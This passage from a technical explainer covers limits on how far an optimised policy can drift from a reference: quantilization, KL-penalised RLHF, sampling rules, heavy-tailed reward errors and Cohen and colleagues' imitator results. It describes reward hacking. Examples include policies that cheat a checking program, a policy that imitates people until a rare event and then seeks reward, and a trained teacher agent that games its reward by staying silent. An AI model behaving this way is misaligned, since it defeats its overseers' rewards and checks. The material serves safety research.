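A quantilizer is only as safe and as capable as p. If p consists of random motor commands, nearly all of a robot's actions will be useless twitching, and f must be extremely small before the robot does anything worthwhile. The usual reply is to take p from people. If human operators with a joystick get a robot to make coffee about half the time, a 25% quantilizer based on a model of those operators could do better than they do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) is more cautious, comparing quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, but then raising the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

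Another objection is that a quantilizer is just an optimiser with a limited output. If p favours strategies with short descriptions, then choosing from the top 2^−n of strategies is about as powerful as choosing the best strategy that fits in n bits, and a strategy that short might be enough to cause a disaster. But this equivalence depends on that choice of p. When p imitates people, a 25% quantilizer resembles an imitator that receives two bits of advice from a very powerful optimiser, and two bits are too few to make the imitator behave in ways it otherwise almost never would.

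Critics also point out that an agent told to do well enough could do so by building a maximiser. MIRI answers that building a maximiser may satisfy a reward threshold but is not a good way to quantilize. If actions that delegate decisions to a maximiser are rare under p, the quantilizer rarely takes them either. The same reasoning addresses the worry that a system could invent thousands of variations of one dangerous action to crowd out the safe ones. The system samples from p instead of from a list, so splitting an action into variations does not increase its total probability.

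Some people have suggested dropping the top of the ranking, for example by drawing from the 85th to the 95th percentile. This helps only if the dangerous actions all score higher than the useful ones. If only harmful actions can earn a high reward, the whole top fraction is bad and the operator has chosen a bad reward. The event bound is also useless if f is too small. With a one-in-a-million catastrophe and f = 0.0001%, the formula gives a bound of 1.

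A harder objection is that ordinary actions may have very large good and bad consequences that cancel out. The quantilizer limits only the costs, so it could keep the harm and lose the benefit. A limit of 100 times an already large cost would then offer little protection. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation, with f = 1, has a guaranteed average result.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design someone could build. In a comment thread in Forethought's newsletter, one participant calls training a quantilizer an open problem. But an operator can approximate one without training, by drawing N answers from p and picking at random from the k with the highest reward. Each draw has at most a 1/k chance of being picked, so no answer can become more than N/k times as likely as under p. Picking from the best 10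 of 1,000 answers limits the increase to a factor of 100, as a 1% quantilizer does.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Language model developers more often use a penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, training typically maximises

E_m[r] − β KL(m‖p),

where E_m[r] is the average reward under m, and β is the price of moving away from p. The reference is often the model that reinforcement learning starts from.

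The policy that maximises this expression is

m*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under p. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x) = β ln(m*(x)/p(x)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β KL(m‖m*).

The first term does not depend on m. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when m = m*. With the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 from the earlier example, β = 1 gives m* = (0.18, 0.29, 0.53), and β = 0.5 gives (0.04, 0.16, 0.80).

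If all rewards lie in a range of width D, the ratio m*(x)/p(x) = exp(r(x)/β)/Z is at most exp(D/β), because Z is an average of exp(r/β) and so is at least exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest reward. So although the objective contains a KL divergence, the maximum divergence of its exact optimum from p is also limited, to at most D/β nats. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) uses the same limit on the ratio.

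| D/β | Largest probability ratio | Limit for a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 4.6 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 20 | 485 million | None |

The actual ratio comes close to the limit only when high rewards are rare under p. Suppose a checking program awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference is right with probability s. Then no answer is more than 1/s times as likely under m* as under the reference, however small β is. If the reference solves a problem 20% of the time, the factor is at most 5. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, and the checking program also accepts an equally rare way of cheating, the optimum may cheat about half the time.

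The formula also shows how strongly a wrong reward can favor a worse answer. *GARDO* (2025) derives that when p gives two answers equal probability, the ratio of the policy's probabilities for them is exp(reward difference/β). With β = 0.1, a worse answer that scores 1 point higher becomes 22,026 times as likely as the better one.

### What a training penalty leaves unproved

The limit of exp(D/β) holds for m*, not for the trained network. Developers repeatedly sample answers, score them and adjust the weights. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, they do not compute the exact optimum by going through all possible responses. The training procedure therefore does not guarantee that the network reaches m*, on the training prompts or any others.

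The penalty is also an average over prompts. Suppose a trained network matches p except on one prompt in 10,000, where it always writes a text that has probability e^−300 under p. Its average KL divergence is only 0.03 nats. Developers must also estimate that average from samples. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 answers will miss it about 90% of the time.

Some training runs also update the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term can come to dominate training and slow further progress, so its developers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same at regular intervals. Each stage then limits only the change from the previous stage, and these changes add up. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement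 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, for exact optima, k stages with penalty β lead to the same policy as one stage with penalty β/k. With D/β = 2, going from one stage to five raises the allowed factor from 7.4 to 22,026. Although resets weaken the limit, in that paper's experiments they produced a higher true reward than a single stage with a similar reward-model score.

Practice varies on whether to use a KL penalty at all. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls KL regularisation a key ingredient of RLHF, where the reward model is a learned estimate of human preferences. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with ordinary reward models, policies trained with the penalty did much better than those trained without it. The penalty was unnecessary when the reward model had learned to score unfamiliar answers cautiously.

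Developers disagree more about whether to keep the KL penalty when training models for reasoning, and *Scaling Up RL* cites several recent projects that argue for removing it. *APO* (2025) compared training with and without the penalty for models that handle images and text. Without it, the model learned reasoning tasks faster at first, but then began to decline and did worse on general benchmarks. The formula for m* also no longer applies without the penalty. A policy that only maximises reward may put all its probability on a single answer that passes the test, however rare that answer was under p.

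Keeping the penalty does not always prevent over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising while real performance falls. *ARMOR* (2026) studied the late phase of training in which this begins, using the best model so far as the reference. The usual penalty did not keep training both stable and improving. KL(m‖p) penalises answers that are unlikely under the reference, but does little to penalise dropping some of the reference's good ways of reasoning. A very strong penalty, with β = 1, held back all changes alike.

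### Sampling from the optimum

An operator who wants the limit to hold on every prompt can leave p's weights alone and apply the reward when the system answers. If the operator clips the rewards to a range with maximum r_max and width D, rejection sampling gives exact draws from m*:

1. Draw an answer y from p.
2. Accept it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β).
3. If the sampler rejects y, draw again.

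The sampler does not need the value of Z. In the three-answer example with β = 1, it accepts A with probability 0.14, B with 0.37 and C with 1, and takes 2.6 draws on average. On each prompt, a faulty or malicious reward can multiply an answer's probability by at most exp(D/β), and the sampler needs at most exp(D/β) draws on average.

Foster and colleagues use a related sampler to help models explore, not for safety. It first estimates Z from draws from the reference. If it accepts nothing within a set number of attempts, it returns an ordinary draw from p, so its output follows m* only approximately. They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of draws needed to find a nearly optimal penalised policy grows with the largest ratio m*/p, up to a limit exponential in 1/β. An operator therefore cannot expect to get answers that are very rare under p without taking a great many draws.

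Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from p and returns the one with the highest reward. It can return a bad answer only if at least one of the n draws is bad, which has probability at most n · p(E). The maximum divergence is therefore at most log₂ n bits for any reward function, even an unbounded one. If the rewards have no ties, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

The table compares three rules that all guarantee a ratio of at most 100. For the KL-penalised sampler, it uses an answer's rank under p as the reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

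| Rule | KL divergence | Average rank of the output | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, f = 1% | 4.6 nats | 99.5% | 100, if the threshold is known |
| Best of 100 | 3.6 nats | 99.0% | 100 |
| KL-penalised sampler, D/β = 4.6 | 0.6 nats | 79% | 4.7 |

For the same worst-case limit, the quantilizer gets the highest-ranked answers, as Taylor's theorem implies. The KL-penalised sampler takes much less compute but stays far below the limit, since its ratios never exceed 4.7 with this reward. The table also shows why it helps to know the selection rule as well as its KL divergence. Best of 100 has a KL divergence of 3.6 nats, which by itself only bounds the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe at about 31%. Knowing that the rule is best of 100 lowers that bound to 1 in 10,000.

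An operator who needs the speed of a trained network can instead treat that network as the untrusted proposal. The operator then passes its answers through the log-ratio filter from the copyright section and caps the number of draws. This restores a limit for each prompt, but the filter will reject many answers if training has moved the network far from p.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

So far the rewards have been bounded, or the rule has capped each probability ratio directly. If the reward is unbounded, a limit on KL divergence may not ensure that a high measured reward reflects true value. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as the sum of the true value V and an error X. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

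The result depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare under p. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward under p has a heavy tail and a finite average, then for any target and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an average reward above the target.

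To build such a policy, they choose a high threshold t and raise the probability that the reward exceeds t to c/t. Since those rewards are all above t, the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence from the original policy is roughly (c/t) ln(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. The figures below use c = 10.

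| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL divergence if P(t) = t^−3 | KL divergence if P(t) = e^−t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

For language models, the theorem also requires that the reward depend only on the finished text and that each step only append a token. Both conditions hold in ordinary RLHF.

Kwa and colleagues then show that the extra reward can bring no gain in the true value V. If V has a light tail, its average can move only slightly when the KL divergence is small. As the divergence goes to zero, the measured reward can rise without limit while the average of V ends up no higher than under p. The closed form for m* also fails in this setting. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) requires exp(r/β) to have a finite average, but when r has a heavy tail, that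 average is infinite for every β.

The result is less damaging if errors are well behaved. If V and X are independent and both have light tails, V is unbounded and the measured reward has a continuous distribution, then the true value under m* grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence matters a great deal here. Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution, and the measurement is exact when V is outside the range from −1 to 1 but has a normal error with variance 4 inside it. The error averages zero for every value of V, yet however high the measured reward climbs, the average true value of the top-scoring answers levels off near 1. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but the highest measurements come mostly from values of V at the top of the range with errors.)

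Limiting maximum divergence would prevent the construction in the table, because that construction multiplies the probability of some outputs by 10^13 at a threshold of 1 million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that limits on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also rule out unlimited reward inflation, for a broad class of tails. However, these limits only restrict the damage. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting only the answers above a very high reward threshold also yields no gain in true value. This selection is a quantilizer with a tiny f, so it can multiply the probability of a rare harm by at most 1/f, but the operator takes on that added risk without any benefit.

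In 2024 Kwa and colleagues tested whether the rewards from two open reward models were heavy-tailed. One model was based on Pythia, with 1.4 billion parameters, and the other was Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The Pythia-based model's rewards for random sequences and Starling's rewards for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random sequences were heavy-tailed.

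They also searched directly for texts that Starling would overrate. The highest score they found was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model gave that text a probability of about e^−1340. A policy that returned it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.019 in average reward. (The paper reports a gain of 0.026, which does not match its inputs.) Selecting high-scoring ordinary answers would gain far more at the same divergence.

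The tests found no sign of the catastrophic case, but they covered only two small models that are now old, and no search could cover all of the more than 10^2000 possible texts. A light tail for the total reward is also only indirect evidence about the error. The theorem proves that bad policies exist within the limit, but it doesn't prove that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the over-optimisation that others had measured came from errors that depend on true value. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

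### An imitation of a trusted policy

All of these limits compare m with p, and in practice p is rarely the policy that anyone actually trusts. An operator may trust careful human experts, but p is a network that learned to predict what such people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, examine this gap. (This is Michael Cohen, not the Cohen who wrote about copyright.)

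KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two policies that are both close to a third need not be close to each other. Suppose the human policy h never takes a certain action. The imitator p takes it 0.5% of the time because its data do not rule the action out, and m is identical to p. Then KL(h‖p) is 0.005 nats and KL(m‖p) is zero, but KL(m‖h) is infinite.

The order of the arguments again explains this. Training an imitator on human data makes KL(h‖p) small, not KL(p‖h). A stricter limit between m and p does not fix this. A 1% quantilizer based on this imitator could take the forbidden action half the time and still meet its own guarantee.

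### Events that have never happened before

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem suggests that the gap is widest in new situations. The theorem concerns an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every program that could have produced the data. The imitator gives each program a starting weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits, and updates the weights as it observes people's actions.

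Any program in this mixture has a second version that behaves the same way until some event E first happens, then pursues maximum reward. The second version needs extra code to detect E, compute the reward and search for a good plan. If this code takes Δ bits, the second version starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Both make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of human data can change their relative weight. When E happens, the imitator therefore still gives the reward-seeking version at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.

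A policy can exploit this by imitating people until E and seeking reward from then on. Its KL divergence from the imitator stays below Δ bits for the rest of its existence, however long that is and however safe the people were. This bound holds for every sequence of actions, so a maximum-divergence limit of Δ bits would also permit the policy. A better measure of difference cannot remove this weakness, because it comes from using the imitator as the reference.

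More data helps very slowly. As an imitator observes more of the world, the simplest event it has not yet seen becomes more complex, and Δ rises. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Solomonoff induction is impossible to run, and the theorem does not give a value of Δ for any real model. Part of Δ is the length of a program that computes the product of the reward target and the imitator's probability for the whole history. That program may be long, though the policy can choose a target that keeps the product simple. Cohen and colleagues argue that a problem with perfectly careful prediction should also worry people who build increasingly careful predictors.

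### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether a real language model has the same weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of Mixtral, an open model released in 2023, played the student and was also the reference policy for the teacher. Another model scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

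They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not find a suitable size for it. Either the penalty failed to restrain the agent once it found a high-reward strategy, or the penalty stopped it from learning. They therefore built a network that enforced a total KL budget for the conversation, 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. The results come from three runs with each budget, after they discarded a fourth 10-nat run in which the agent had learned too little.

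With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which earned 0.5 because an empty reply counts as neutral. The first few empty turns used much of the 20 nats. After that, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more rewarded replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it moved toward the same behaviour with moderate success.

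GPT-3.5 Turbo was used to compare pairs of conversations. It chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat teacher in 85% of cases and over the 20-nat teacher in 89%. It chose the 10-nat teacher over the 20-nat teacher in 82%.

A budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens averages only 0.08 nats per token. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation but kept the total budget the same, halving the average per token, the share of empty turns stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. A low average per token therefore doesn't rule out a lasting change in behaviour, because the agent can use the budget at the start to make that change.

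The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a simple, unusual behaviour can add little KL divergence from a predictive model, and that reinforcement learning can find it. Cohen and colleagues guess, without a count, that real teachers stay silent like this in fewer than one in 22,000 conversations, which would put the agent farther from real people than from Mixtral. The experiment did not involve an unprecedented event, and the teacher it produced was rude rather than dangerous.

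### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious imitator as the reference. It keeps a set of models that are still plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall. If two plausible models give (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the imitator uses (0.2, 0.3, 0.2) and asks for help 30% of the time. The copyright construction takes the same minimum but rescales it to sum to 1, which would break the guarantee here.

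If the true human policy h is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than h does. For any policy m, the log ratio of m to the imitator is then at least as large as the log ratio of m to h on every action. The same holds for the averages of these ratios under m, which are the KL divergences, so any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of h. If the budget is finite, the policy never takes an action that a human would never take.

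The size of the set depends on a threshold α. If h starts with weight w, choosing α below δw keeps h in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. But a program that describes a person's behaviour would be very long, so w and α would be tiny. The set would then be enormous and contain many models that disagree, so the imitator would presumably ask for help often, at least at first.

Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time, so the requests become rarer. They can still continue indefinitely. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would meet the condition, and the imitator would ask for help about 200 times in the first 10,000 steps.

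Nobody knows how to build the imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that a group of separately trained networks might approximate the set of plausible models, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible. The guarantee would fail in any situation where all the networks gave a dangerous action a higher probability than a person would.
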